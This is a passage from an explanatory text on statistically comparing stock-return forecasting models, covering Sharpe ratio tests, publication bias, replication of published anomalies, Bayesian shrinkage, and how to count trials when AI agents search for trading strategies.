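where the Sharpe ratios are monthly, $T$ is the number of months and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two portfolios' returns. The term $2 - 2\rho$ comes from noise in the average returns. The rest comes from noise in the standard deviations and is usually small. A high correlation helps because luck that affects both portfolios cancels out of the comparison.

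NN4 has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.390, and the three-layer network has one of 0.346. The table shows how the result over 360 months depends on the assumed correlation, with annualized standard errors.

| Assumed correlation | Standard error of the gap | Gap of 0.15 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 2.4 |

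The gap is significant at the 5% level only if the correlation is above about 0.92. With a correlation of 0.7, it would take roughly 110 years of data to establish a gap of this size.

Even these figures are biased in NN4's favor, because it was chosen as the winner on the same sample. If twelve equally good and uncorrelated models were compared over 30 years, the top-ranked model's annualized Sharpe ratio would exceed the runner-up's by about 0.09 on average, purely by chance.

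The evidence that NN4 outperforms the three-variable regression is much stronger. The gap between 1.35 and 0.61 is 2.8 standard errors if the two portfolios are uncorrelated, and more if they are positively correlated.

The formula assumes that returns are normal and independent from month to month. In 2008, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed a bootstrap for more realistic returns, which can be extreme and dependent over time. Like White's Reality Check, it builds artificial histories from blocks of consecutive months to estimate how often luck alone would produce so large a gap. It divides each gap by a standard error that allows for both features and is re-estimated in each artificial history.

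The researcher has to choose the length of the blocks. According to *Technical Trading*, using very short blocks is almost the same as assuming the months are independent, while using very long ones makes the results noisy. The notes describe a method by Dimitris Politis and Halbert White for choosing the average length from the data.

### Comparing forecast errors

The models can also be compared by accuracy. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It subtracts one model's squared error from the other's in each period, then tests whether the average difference is zero.

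Stock forecasts need an adjustment. With 6,200 stocks and 360 months there are about 2.2 million pairs of errors, but a single event can move thousands of stocks at once, so these are far from independent. Gu and colleagues therefore average across stocks first:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\left(e_{1,i,t}^2 - e_{2,i,t}^2\right), \qquad DM = \frac{\bar d}{SE(\bar d)}$$

Here $e_{1,i,t}$ and $e_{2,i,t}$ are the two models' errors for stock $i$ in month $t$, and $n_t$ is the number of stocks in that month. The formula gives one number per month. The standard error is Newey-West, and a positive result favours the second model.

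The twelve models in the portfolio tests form 66 pairs, and the test finds a significant difference at the 5% level in 11 of them. In all 11, a neural network beats the three-variable regression, the elastic net or the generalised linear model. The test finds no significant difference between the networks and the trees, or even between the networks and partial least squares or principal components regression. The statistic comparing NN4 with the three-layer network is 0.32, slightly in favour of the three-layer network.

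Gu and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons, which raises the one-sided threshold to 2.64. Only NN4's advantage over the generalised linear model passes, with a statistic of 2.68. Correcting for all 66 pairs would raise the threshold to about 3.17, and no comparison would pass. They argue that false positives should be scattered at random, whereas their significant results follow a pattern in which non-linear models beat linear ones. This argument is reasonable, but the networks make similar forecasts, so the same luck could have helped them all and produced that pattern.

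Two models can forecast about equally well but differ in how profitable their portfolios are. NN4 and the random forest are almost tied on forecast errors, with a statistic of 0.34. Their Sharpe ratios are 1.35 and 0.98, a gap of about 2 standard errors if the correlation between the portfolios is 0.5, and about 2.5 if it is 0.7.

### Does one model add anything to another?

An investor who already uses one model may not care which is better. The question is whether a second model would improve the portfolio, and a regression of one spread on the other can answer it:

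$$S_{1,t} = a + b\,S_{2,t} + e_t$$

The intercept $a$ is the alpha of the first model with the second model's portfolio as the only factor. The least-squares slope is $b = \rho\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two spreads. Substituting it gives

$$a = \sigma_1\,(SR_1 - \rho\,SR_2)$$

So the intercept is positive whenever the first model's Sharpe ratio is more than $\rho$ times the second's. Two equally good models with a correlation below 1 both have positive intercepts, because each diversifies the other. A significant intercept therefore shows that a model is useful alongside the other, not that it is better.

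If the correlation were 0.7, NN4 would have an intercept of 0.86% a month against the three-layer network (t-statistic 3.7), and the three-layer network would have an intercept of 0.45% against NN4 (t-statistic 1.8). If the correlation were 0.9, NN4's intercept would fall to 0.45% (t-statistic 3.2) and the three-layer network's to about zero. An investor with NN4 would then have little reason to add the three-layer network, even though the gap between the two networks' Sharpe ratios is not significant.

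### The model confidence set

Comparing twelve models in pairs takes 66 tests, which will produce some false positives and may contradict one another. For example, model A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is significantly better than C. In 2011, Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed an alternative called the model confidence set, a group of models that contains the best one with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

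The researcher first chooses a loss, a number that is lower for better results. It could be the average squared error in a month, or the month's profit with a minus sign. The procedure is then:

1. Start with all the models.
2. For each model, calculate how much its average loss exceeds the average for all models still in the set, and divide by the standard error.
3. Use a bootstrap to test whether all the remaining models are equally good. The test statistic is the largest value from step 2.
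4. If the test rejects equality, remove the model with the largest value and go back to step 2.
5. If it does not reject, stop. The remaining models are the confidence set.

In an invented example, a researcher compares four models, A, B, C and D. The first test has a p-value of 0.002, so the researcher removes the worst model, D. The second has a p-value of 0.03, so the researcher removes C too. The third has a p-value of 0.41, and the procedure stops with A and B. The data don't show that A is better than B, even if A has the better average.

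Repeating the test does not increase the chance of a false positive in the usual way. With enough data, the procedure eliminates the clearly worse models first, so it can eliminate a best model only when all the remaining models are equally good. At that point, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis that they are equally good, and the procedure ends the first time the test fails to reject.

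Noisy data can keep a poor model in the confidence set, so a large set does not mean that the models are equally good. Applied to the forecast errors of Gu and colleagues, the procedure would probably keep most of the models. In the pairwise tests, only three of the other eleven models are significantly less accurate than the three-layer network, which has the highest R-squared.

### Averaging instead of choosing

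A researcher who can't identify the best model can combine them. Gu and colleagues took an equal-weighted average of eleven models, leaving out the three-variable regression, and compared it with their rule of switching each year to the model with the best validation R-squared.

| Method | R-squared | Value-weighted Sharpe ratio | Equal-weighted Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN4 throughout | 0.39% | 1.35 | 2.45 |
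| Average of eleven models | 0.43% | 1.33 | 2.49 |
| Best validation record each year | 0.45% | 1.23 | 2.42 |

The average almost matched NN4 with value weights and beat every individual model with equal weights. Using it did not require knowing in 1987 that NN4 would win. The validation data gave little indication of that, since the yearly rule picked the three-layer network 11 times, the one-layer network seven times, boosted trees six times, the two-layer network five times and NN4 only once.

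Yearly selection had the highest R-squared but the lowest Sharpe ratios of the three. Its gain in R-squared over the best networks is not statistically significant, and the gap between the value-weighted Sharpe ratios of 1.33 and 1.23 is only about 1.2 standard errors, even with a correlation of 0.9. The reason to average is therefore to avoid a choice the data can't support, since the results don't show that averaging reliably earns more than selection.

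Averaging helps because the models don't all have their bad months at the same time. The eleven value-weighted portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.96, compared with 1.33 for the combination. If the combination is a plain average of the portfolios' returns, its Sharpe ratio implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between them. The returns of two neural networks trained on the same data are presumably more correlated than that, so 0.7 to 0.9 is a plausible range for NN4 and the three-layer network.

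### Two recent comparisons

Rahimikia and colleagues compared ten conventional models with time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many time series to forecast new ones. These are some of their results for US stocks, with 512 days of past returns as input. The Sharpe ratios are for equal-weighted portfolios before trading costs.

| Model | R-squared | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
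| CatBoost (boosted trees) | −0.03% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on US returns | −0.59% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, trained from scratch on global returns and company characteristics | −1.28% | 7.62 |
| Toto, with no training on this data set | −110.78% | 6.10 |

CatBoost has the best R-squared, but TimesFM, a design from Google, has the best Sharpe ratio. Toto's squared errors were more than twice as large as those from forecasting zero for every stock, yet its portfolio did nearly as well as CatBoost's. Changing a model's settings could also move the two measures in opposite directions. When TimesFM processed past returns in longer segments, its R-squared rose by 45 percentage points and its Sharpe ratio fell by 3.66.

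Rahimikia and colleagues test differences in forecast accuracy using the same version of the Diebold-Mariano test as Gu and colleagues, but on daily data. CatBoost had significantly smaller errors than all the foundation models trained on the enlarged data sets. They warn that with so many pairs of models compared, some significant results may be false positives. In their main results, they rank the Sharpe ratios without testing the differences.

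The Jobson-Korkie formula with Memmel's correction can fill part of that gap. Over 23 years of daily returns, TimesFM's Sharpe ratio lead of 1.23 over CatBoost is about 4 standard errors, even if the portfolios are uncorrelated. That is probably too large to be luck, although extreme daily returns make the formula understate the standard error, and this version of TimesFM is one of many that the researchers tried. The lead is less certain after costs. If every position incurs a daily charge, the Sharpe ratios fall to 0.60 for TimesFM and 0.16 for CatBoost, a difference of 1.5 standard errors with no correlation and 2.1 with a correlation of 0.5.

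The ranking also depends on the weighting. Chronos ranks below CatBoost with equal weights, but with value weights its Sharpe ratio is 1.04, compared with 0.32 for CatBoost. By the same formula, both gaps exceed 2 standard errors, so each model may really be better at a different task.

*FactorBench* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) compares nine programs that search automatically for formulas or code to predict stock returns. It runs each program three times in each of five stock markets and tests the results from January 2024 to October 2025. The table shows three of the programs and Alpha101, a fixed library of published formulas. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and returns, and the adjusted version removes the part related to five known patterns, such as momentum. The Sharpe ratios are after costs.

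| Method | Information coefficient | Adjusted coefficient | Long-only Sharpe ratio | Long-short Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | 0.0253 | 0.0011 | 1.193 | 0.679 |
| AlphaQCM | 0.0191 | 0.0175 | 1.313 | 0.668 |
| AlphaAgent | 0.0030 | −0.0025 | 1.027 | −0.087 |
| Alpha101 | 0.0238 | 0.0237 | 1.241 | 0.319 |

R&D-Agent, which uses a language model to write code, has the best long-short Sharpe ratio by 0.011. AlphaQCM, which uses reinforcement learning, has a higher long-only Sharpe ratio and a much higher adjusted coefficient. Alpha101, which uses no search, has the highest adjusted coefficient.

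Wang and Ventre rank the methods on these measures without testing the differences between them. A Sharpe ratio measured over 22 months has a standard error of about 0.74, which falls to about 0.33 when averaged across five markets, if the markets are independent. With an error of 0.33, the best of nine equally good programs would beat the worst by about 1.0 on average if their results were uncorrelated, and by about 0.7 if the correlation were 0.5. The actual gap, between R&D-Agent and AlphaAgent, is 0.77.

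Luck alone could therefore explain the whole long-short ranking. Wang and Ventre conclude that no type of program consistently dominates, which fits these results. But over such a short test period, even a substantial advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

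## What if nobody knows how many models were tried?

Corrections for multiple testing need a count of trials, and published papers rarely report one. Journals prefer significant results, so most failed tests go unpublished (publication bias). A reader who sees a t-statistic of 2.5 can't tell whether it came from a single test or from the best of a hundred. Economists have tried to estimate the number of hidden tests from published results, but they disagree about what the estimates mean. But when AI agents run the search, software can log every trial.

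### Estimating the hidden tests

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, collected 316 return patterns from 313 papers. They first calculated how large a t-statistic would have to be if those were the only patterns anyone had tested. They then estimated that 71% of all the patterns tried are missing from the record, which raises the hurdles further:

| Method | Hurdle if all tests were published | Hurdle allowing for hidden tests |
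|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | 3.78 | 4.01 |
| Holm, 5% | 3.64 | 3.96 |
| False discovery rate, 1% | 3.39 | 3.68 |
| False discovery rate, 5% | 2.78 | 3.18 |

The last two rows use a strict version of the Benjamini-Hochberg method that works for any correlation between the tests. Harvey and colleagues recommend a t-statistic above 3.0 for a newly discovered pattern. They would accept a lower one for a pattern derived from economic theory, because theory leaves less room for searching, but they consider 2.0 too low even then. Seven of the nine significant value-weighted alphas in the study by Gu and colleagues have t-statistics above 3.0.

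We can learn something about the missing t-statistics from the published ones. If every pattern were worthless and journals accepted anything beyond 1.96, only about one published t-statistic in twenty would be beyond 3. The median is 3.16 in the sample that Harvey and colleagues use, which includes an allowance for missing results, so many of the patterns must be real.

Harvey and colleagues' main model assumes that some patterns have a true average return of zero and the rest have positive averages. It also assumes that researchers published every result with a t-statistic above 2.57, but only half of those between 1.96 and 2.57. Harvey and colleagues then estimated the number of trials and the share of zero-return patterns that best reproduce the published results. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between patterns, they estimated 1,378 trials, 44% of them of patterns with a true average return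 of zero.

They nevertheless argued that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the model implies the opposite. If 44.4% of 1,378 patterns are worthless, about 612 are, and 5% of those, or 31, will be significant by chance. The model has 353 significant results in total, so about 9% of them are false. Among published results, only about 6% are false, because many of the false positives are marginal results that never reached print. Chen (2021) had already made this case in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*.

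The confusion comes from treating patterns that are not significant under a strict test as false. Of 296 significant published patterns, 158 fail Bonferroni's hurdle and 142 fail Holm's. But Chen and Zimmermann calculate that, in Harvey and colleagues' own model, 81% of the patterns with t-statistics between 1.96 and 3.0 are real.

The case for a high hurdle is stronger if more tests are hidden than the main model assumes. Harvey and colleagues also tried a version in which two-thirds of the marginal results are missing. The best fit was then 2,696 trials, 72% of them worthless, and by the same arithmetic, about 15% of the published findings are false. That is well short of "most" but more than twice the earlier figure, and the increase comes from changing one assumption that nobody can check directly.

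Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many errors to tolerate. In the main model, a hurdle of 2.27 keeps the false discovery rate at 5%, while keeping it at 1% requires a hurdle of 2.95. A researcher who wants to avoid nearly all false discoveries will choose the higher hurdle and miss many real ones.

### Do the published patterns replicate?

Repeating the original tests is a more direct check. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang did this in 2020 for 452 published patterns, using NYSE breakpoints and value weights to limit the influence of microcaps. Zheng (2026) reports in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* that 65% of the patterns had t-statistics below 1.96, and 82% fell short of a multiple-testing hurdle of 2.78. The best argument for limiting the influence of microcaps is that a large investor can make little use of a pattern that exists only among them.

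Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, start from the 35% that passed and show how the figure changes with the method:

| Step | Share of patterns that are significant |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35.0% |
| New sample and portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out patterns that were not significant in the original studies | 61.3% |
| Test alpha relative to the market, instead of the average return | 82.4% |
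| Correct for multiple testing with the strict false discovery method | 75.6% |
| Correct with a Bayesian model instead | 82.4% |

The final 82.4% is 98 of 119 patterns. Most of the increase comes from the new construction and the switch to alpha, which are both choices about what to measure. The new construction uses a longer sample, adds 15 patterns, sorts stocks into thirds instead of tenths, and caps the weights of the largest companies.

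Jensen and colleagues defend the switch to alpha with the example of a strategy that buys stocks with low betas and shorts those with high betas. The theory behind it predicts a positive alpha but an average return close to zero, so an insignificant average return is no evidence against it. This is a good argument for that strategy. But the market alone is an easy benchmark, and a strategy that mostly repeats value or momentum can have a large one-factor alpha. The 98 patterns are therefore far fewer than 98 separate discoveries. Jensen and colleagues agree that many are variations on the same idea and group them into 13 themes. (Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an asset manager, which could benefit if such patterns are real.)

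Chen and Zimmermann ask the narrower question of whether following the original method gives the original result, and find that it nearly always does. Across their 207 predictors, the reproduced t-statistics match the published ones on average. They attribute most of Hou, Xue and Zhang's failures to the choice of strategies, since the original studies had clearly shown only about 26% of them to be significant. Bringing microcaps back lowers the failure rate from 65% to 43%, so microcaps explain about a third of the failures.

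These results conflict less than they appear to. A pattern can match its original t-statistic when stocks are equally weighted and have a significant alpha relative to the market, while its return among large companies is too small to be significant. Chen and Zimmermann find that value weighting reduces the average predictor's return by roughly 35%. They attribute this to differences in how easily stocks trade, whereas a chance result would not be expected to be stronger in small stocks.

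### Shrinking an estimate towards zero

The Bayesian model in the table corrects for luck by pulling every estimated alpha towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. The formula is the one for the winner's curse, with zero in place of the group average. It requires a prior, a description of how common different true alphas are before anyone looks at the result in question. For a normal prior with standard deviation $\tau$ and an estimate $\hat\alpha$ with standard error $s$, it gives

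$$E[\alpha \mid \hat\alpha] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,\hat\alpha$$

Suppose a strategy has an estimated alpha of 0.6% a month with a standard error of 0.2%, and the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3%. Multiplying the estimate by 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04), or 0.69, shrinks it to about 0.42%. The standard deviation falls to 0.17%, which leaves a probability of about 0.6% that the true alpha is negative. If the original estimate used 360 months of data, the prior has the same effect as adding another 160 months in which the strategy had no alpha.

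The formula contains no count of trials. The answer is still 0.42% even if a journal published the result only because its t-statistic was above 2. Anyone who has the estimate and its standard error already knows that the t-statistic is 3, so learning that it passed the journal's cutoff adds no information. This holds as long as publication depended only on the t-statistic.

The hidden tests instead affect the choice of prior, so a dispute about their number becomes a dispute about the prior's width, $\tau$. If researchers tried thousands of worthless ideas for each good one, true alphas are mostly close to zero and $\tau$ should be small. The same estimate would shrink to 0.12% with a $\tau$ of 0.1%, but only to 0.54% with a $\tau$ of 0.6%.

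### Learning the prior from all the findings

Researchers can estimate the prior from the published results, a method called empirical Bayes. In Chen and Zimmermann's simplest version, each idea's t-statistic is a true value plus noise with a standard deviation of one. The true values are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $k$, so the t-statistics have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+k^2}$. Only t-statistics above 2 are published. The researcher chooses the $k$ that best reproduces the published t-statistics.

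A $k$ of about 3 fits best. The table shows what share of the t-statistics above 2 also exceed higher values.

| t-statistic | If every idea were worthless | Model with $k = 3$ | Published predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 6% | 65% | 66% |
| Above 4 | 0.1% | 39% | 40% |
| Above 6 | almost 0% | 11% | 14% |

With a $k$ of 3, each t-statistic shrinks by 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. More elaborate models give shrinkage of between 8% and 17%, and Chen and Zimmermann estimate that publication bias accounts for about 12% of the average published return. Their best argument is the number of very large t-statistics. A worthless strategy has a t-statistic beyond 4 about once in 16,000 tests, so it would take well over a million tests to produce the 74 published predictors above that level by luck.

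They also check 18,113 accounting signals of the kind that Li and colleagues used, which never had to pass a journal's review. About 30% had t-statistics beyond 2, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. But those portfolios were equally weighted, so much of the evidence comes from small stocks.

Jensen and colleagues go further and use related findings to estimate each alpha. Suppose two versions of a value strategy have the same true alpha, and the errors in their estimates have a correlation of 0.5. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.2%, and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3% as before. If both estimates are 0.6%, the shrunken alpha is 0.45%, up from 0.42% with one estimate alone. If the second estimate is zero, the shrunken alpha falls to about 0.23%. Two versions with perfectly correlated errors are no more informative than one. The full model is less rigid because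 each strategy's alpha has a part of its own as well as a part shared with others.

Jensen and colleagues differ most clearly from Harvey and colleagues here. Under Bonferroni's method, every additional test makes the existing findings less convincing. In the Bayesian model, a successful related strategy makes them more convincing, because it is evidence that the shared alpha is real. But that evidence is biased if the related strategies that failed are missing. Jensen and colleagues tried to remove this bias by basing the prior only on out-of-sample returns or on Harvey and colleagues' estimates. The replication rate fell from 82.4% to 81.5%, and to 79.8% with a more cautious prior.

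They also tracked the patterns that their method accepts but the strict false discovery method rejects. From 1990 to 2020, counting only returns after each original study's sample ended, a portfolio of these patterns had an information ratio of 0.93 relative to the US market. An investor who used the strict method would have missed substantial profit, at least before trading costs.

A prior learned from simple patterns may not suit a machine-learning portfolio. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3%, NN4's alpha of 1.76% would shrink to 0.90%, because under this prior a true alpha above 1% is almost impossible. Yet a model that combines hundreds of predictors could plausibly earn more than any one of them. But training such a model also involves many more choices than a simple sort, which creates more opportunities for hidden trials.

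### What happens after publication?

Testing a model on new returns requires neither a prior nor a count of trials. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 published predictors and reported in 2016 that returns were 26% lower after the original samples ended and 58% lower after publication.

The decline has two main explanations. Statistical bias inflates the original estimate, and this inflation should disappear as soon as the sample ends. Trading can also remove a real pattern once investors know about it, which should happen mostly after publication. The 26% drop before publication is a rough upper limit on the bias, because some of it may come from investors who learned of the research early. The further drop of 32 percentage points after publication is more likely to be a real change in returns. However, the period between the end of the sample and publication is short, and Chen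 and Zimmermann put the standard error of the 26% at around 10 points, so the bias could be close to zero or as high as 46%.

The timing of the decline also suggests that trading contributed to it. In Chen and Zimmermann's data, returns were about 25% lower three years after the samples ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. These are three-year averages, so a sudden drop would look gradual, but only for the first three years. Chen and Zimmermann attribute 12 percentage points of the 50% decline to publication bias and the other 38 to real changes in expected returns.

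Harvey and colleagues, however, point out that McLean and Pontiff left out 12 of the 97 predictors because they could not reproduce the original results. Counting those 12 as a complete loss would raise the 26% to about 35%.

Returns from before the original samples began pose a more serious challenge. Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts found in 2018 that these were also much weaker, and concluded that most accounting-based patterns probably result from data snooping. Investors cannot have traded away a pattern decades before anyone published it. Chen and Zimmermann reply that the earlier market had fewer of the small, hard-to-trade stocks in which such patterns are strongest. They may be right, but their reply is hard to test because a different market could explain almost any failure outside the original sample.

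Shrinkage predicts lower returns after publication even if trading has no effect. Jensen and colleagues found that patterns with higher original alphas also had higher alphas later, as expected if the alphas are real. The decline was somewhat larger than their model predicted, and they accept that either trading or data mining could explain the difference.

The estimate of 12% applies only to forecasts of which stocks will outperform others. For forecasts of the whole market, the record is much worse. Chen and Zimmermann discuss a replication of 21 predictors that had originally appeared to work in real time. Only ten kept the same sign, and none was significant at the 1% level.

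### Searches run by AI agents

An AI agent that looks for trading strategies is typically a language model that proposes a rule, runs a backtest, reads the result and proposes another. Huang and Fan (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, built an agent that writes formulas to turn US stock prices and trading volumes into signals. A long-short portfolio that combined the signals returned 54.81% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.75. The system tests each signal out of sample and requires an economic rationale for it. But it also uses the results of earlier rounds to decide what to try next, so a reader needs to know how many formulas it tried and which data guided its choices.

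The number of trials depends partly on how the researcher picks the winner. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who tests four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. Picking the combination with the best average means choosing among 12 candidates, while picking the best single run means choosing among as many as 60. A complete log also has to include failed candidates, changes the researcher made after seeing returns, and the decision to stop.

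Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that automatically records every backtest. The AI agent proposing strategies can combine only approved data and operations, so it cannot use future prices. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks using data from 2017 to 2021, and the system logged 102 trials. The best strategy bet against recent price moves and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. This was above the 1.21 expected from luck after that many trials, but the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was below the usual threshold of 0.95. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. A search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also found no strategy that passed the threshold, and the Sharpe ratio of its best one fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

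Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 35 in the first period and 51 in the second, and it easily passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test. Adjusting for the number of trials corrects for luck, but it cannot detect the use of future information.

In a second study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay made the hurdle part of the search, so that the system could report finding nothing. He fixed the rules before the first run and ran 53 searches of up to 100 candidates each. The 16 searches without a hurdle all reported a strategy. Of the 37 with a hurdle, 36 reported no discovery. The one strategy that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54, so the later data did not confirm it.

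By one measure, the 100 or so trials in a typical search contained only six to eight independent return streams. Nikolopoulos's simulations showed that such estimates can be much too low, so using them in place of the full count would be risky.

When a statistical test is part of a search, the search can adapt to pass the test without finding real profit. Somebody therefore has to judge the result with rules and data that the search cannot influence.

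Neither study shows that the agents' strategies were worthless. A four-year test can detect only large profits, and the second study contained no strategy known to be good, so nobody can tell how many good strategies would fail the hurdle. Stronger models might also find better strategies.

### Planting true signals

Zheng addressed the question of rejected good strategies by planting them. Each simulated data set had 40 strategies, of which five had a real profit. One approach simply took the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio over 322 days. The other accepted a strategy only if it passed four checks, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95 and a profit that survived the removal of its best five days. These are the results of 400 simulations at each strength, where strength means the t-statistic that a real strategy would have on average:

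| Strength of the real strategies | Errors when always taking the best | Simulations in which a strategy passed the checks | Errors among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the real strategies were weak, the checks prevented most errors but also rejected nearly every strategy. When the real strategies were strong, the best performer was almost always a real one, so the main effect of the checks was to reject real strategies. The 40% in the first row is based on only about seven accepted strategies, so it is very imprecise.

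Zheng tested whether the checks did more than reject strategies by comparing them with a rule that decided at random whether to accept the best performer, and accepted it as often as the checks did. At a strength of 1.44, 20% of the random rule's acceptances were errors, compared with none of the checks' acceptances. The checks therefore carried information, although each percentage comes from only about 19 acceptances.

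Zheng also found that such checks can fail unnoticed. In simulations where all the strategies moved with the market, the checks rejected every candidate when applied to total returns, even real strategies with a t-statistic of 4, because market movements made every strategy look too noisy. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the checks picked a real strategy in 98% of simulations. This problem matters most for long-only portfolios. A search that reports no discoveries may therefore have a faulty test, and planting a known signal in the data is a simple way to find out.

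### Keeping data sealed

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that keeps the final test data sealed. A language model proposes rules in a fixed format, and separate code tests them on a discovery period and then a validation period. The few rules that pass both can be tested once on the final period. The system writes a permanent record before it opens the final data, so a test that crashes still counts as the only attempt. It also rejects near-copies of earlier proposals and logs every result, including failures.

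Zhang reports about two dozen research campaigns on stocks, options, cryptocurrencies and prediction markets, ranging in size from a handful of hypotheses to 232 trading rules. Two findings met the standards set for them. Stocks with a high share of off-exchange trading tend to earn lower returns, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8, and the day's biggest losers tend to rebound after a market-wide crash. The second finding came from a campaign whose registered hypothesis, that large moves in individual stocks continue, had failed, so it is closer to a new hypothesis than a confirmed one.

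The most useful result came from a rule that failed its final test. A language model proposed the rule, which sold options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the discovery period and 3.34 in the validation period, but 0.26 in the sealed data. Without the sealed test, the rule would have looked excellent. That test included only 72 trades, so it is a noisy measure of the rule's true value, but it does not support a ratio near 3.

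### Comparing the remedies

A registered plan fixes the hypothesis, the data and the test before the researcher sees any results. One registered hypothesis counts as one trial, so the ordinary hurdle of about 2 is appropriate. This works best when the data don't exist yet, because a researcher using historical data may already know roughly what worked. Gençay registered a trading system that was already in use and tested it on gold. The system gained 34% from 2007 to 2016 and lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while holding gold returned 257%. Only the second period was a fair test, because the system was developed during the first. Researchers can also register many plans and publish only one, unless the whole registry is public.

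Sealed data protect against repeated testing, but not against what the researcher or a language model already knows about the period. A hold-out test works only once, so a sealed period is worth saving for a strategy that has passed every other test. Zhang left one sealed period unopened because every candidate had already failed.

A full log of the models tried provides the count that published research lacks. In Zhang's system, each record includes a code calculated from the previous one, so anyone can detect later changes. But a log covers only its own search, so its count is a minimum. It leaves out the papers the researcher read beforehand and any successful strategies described in a language model's training text.

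Live results are the only ones that nobody could have seen when choosing a model, but they are a fair test only if researchers report every strategy they launched, not just the winners. They also take a long time to collect. If NN4's Sharpe ratio of 1.35 fell by 58%, as the average predictor's return did after publication, it would be 0.57, and an investor would need about twelve years of live returns to reach a t-statistic of 1.96.
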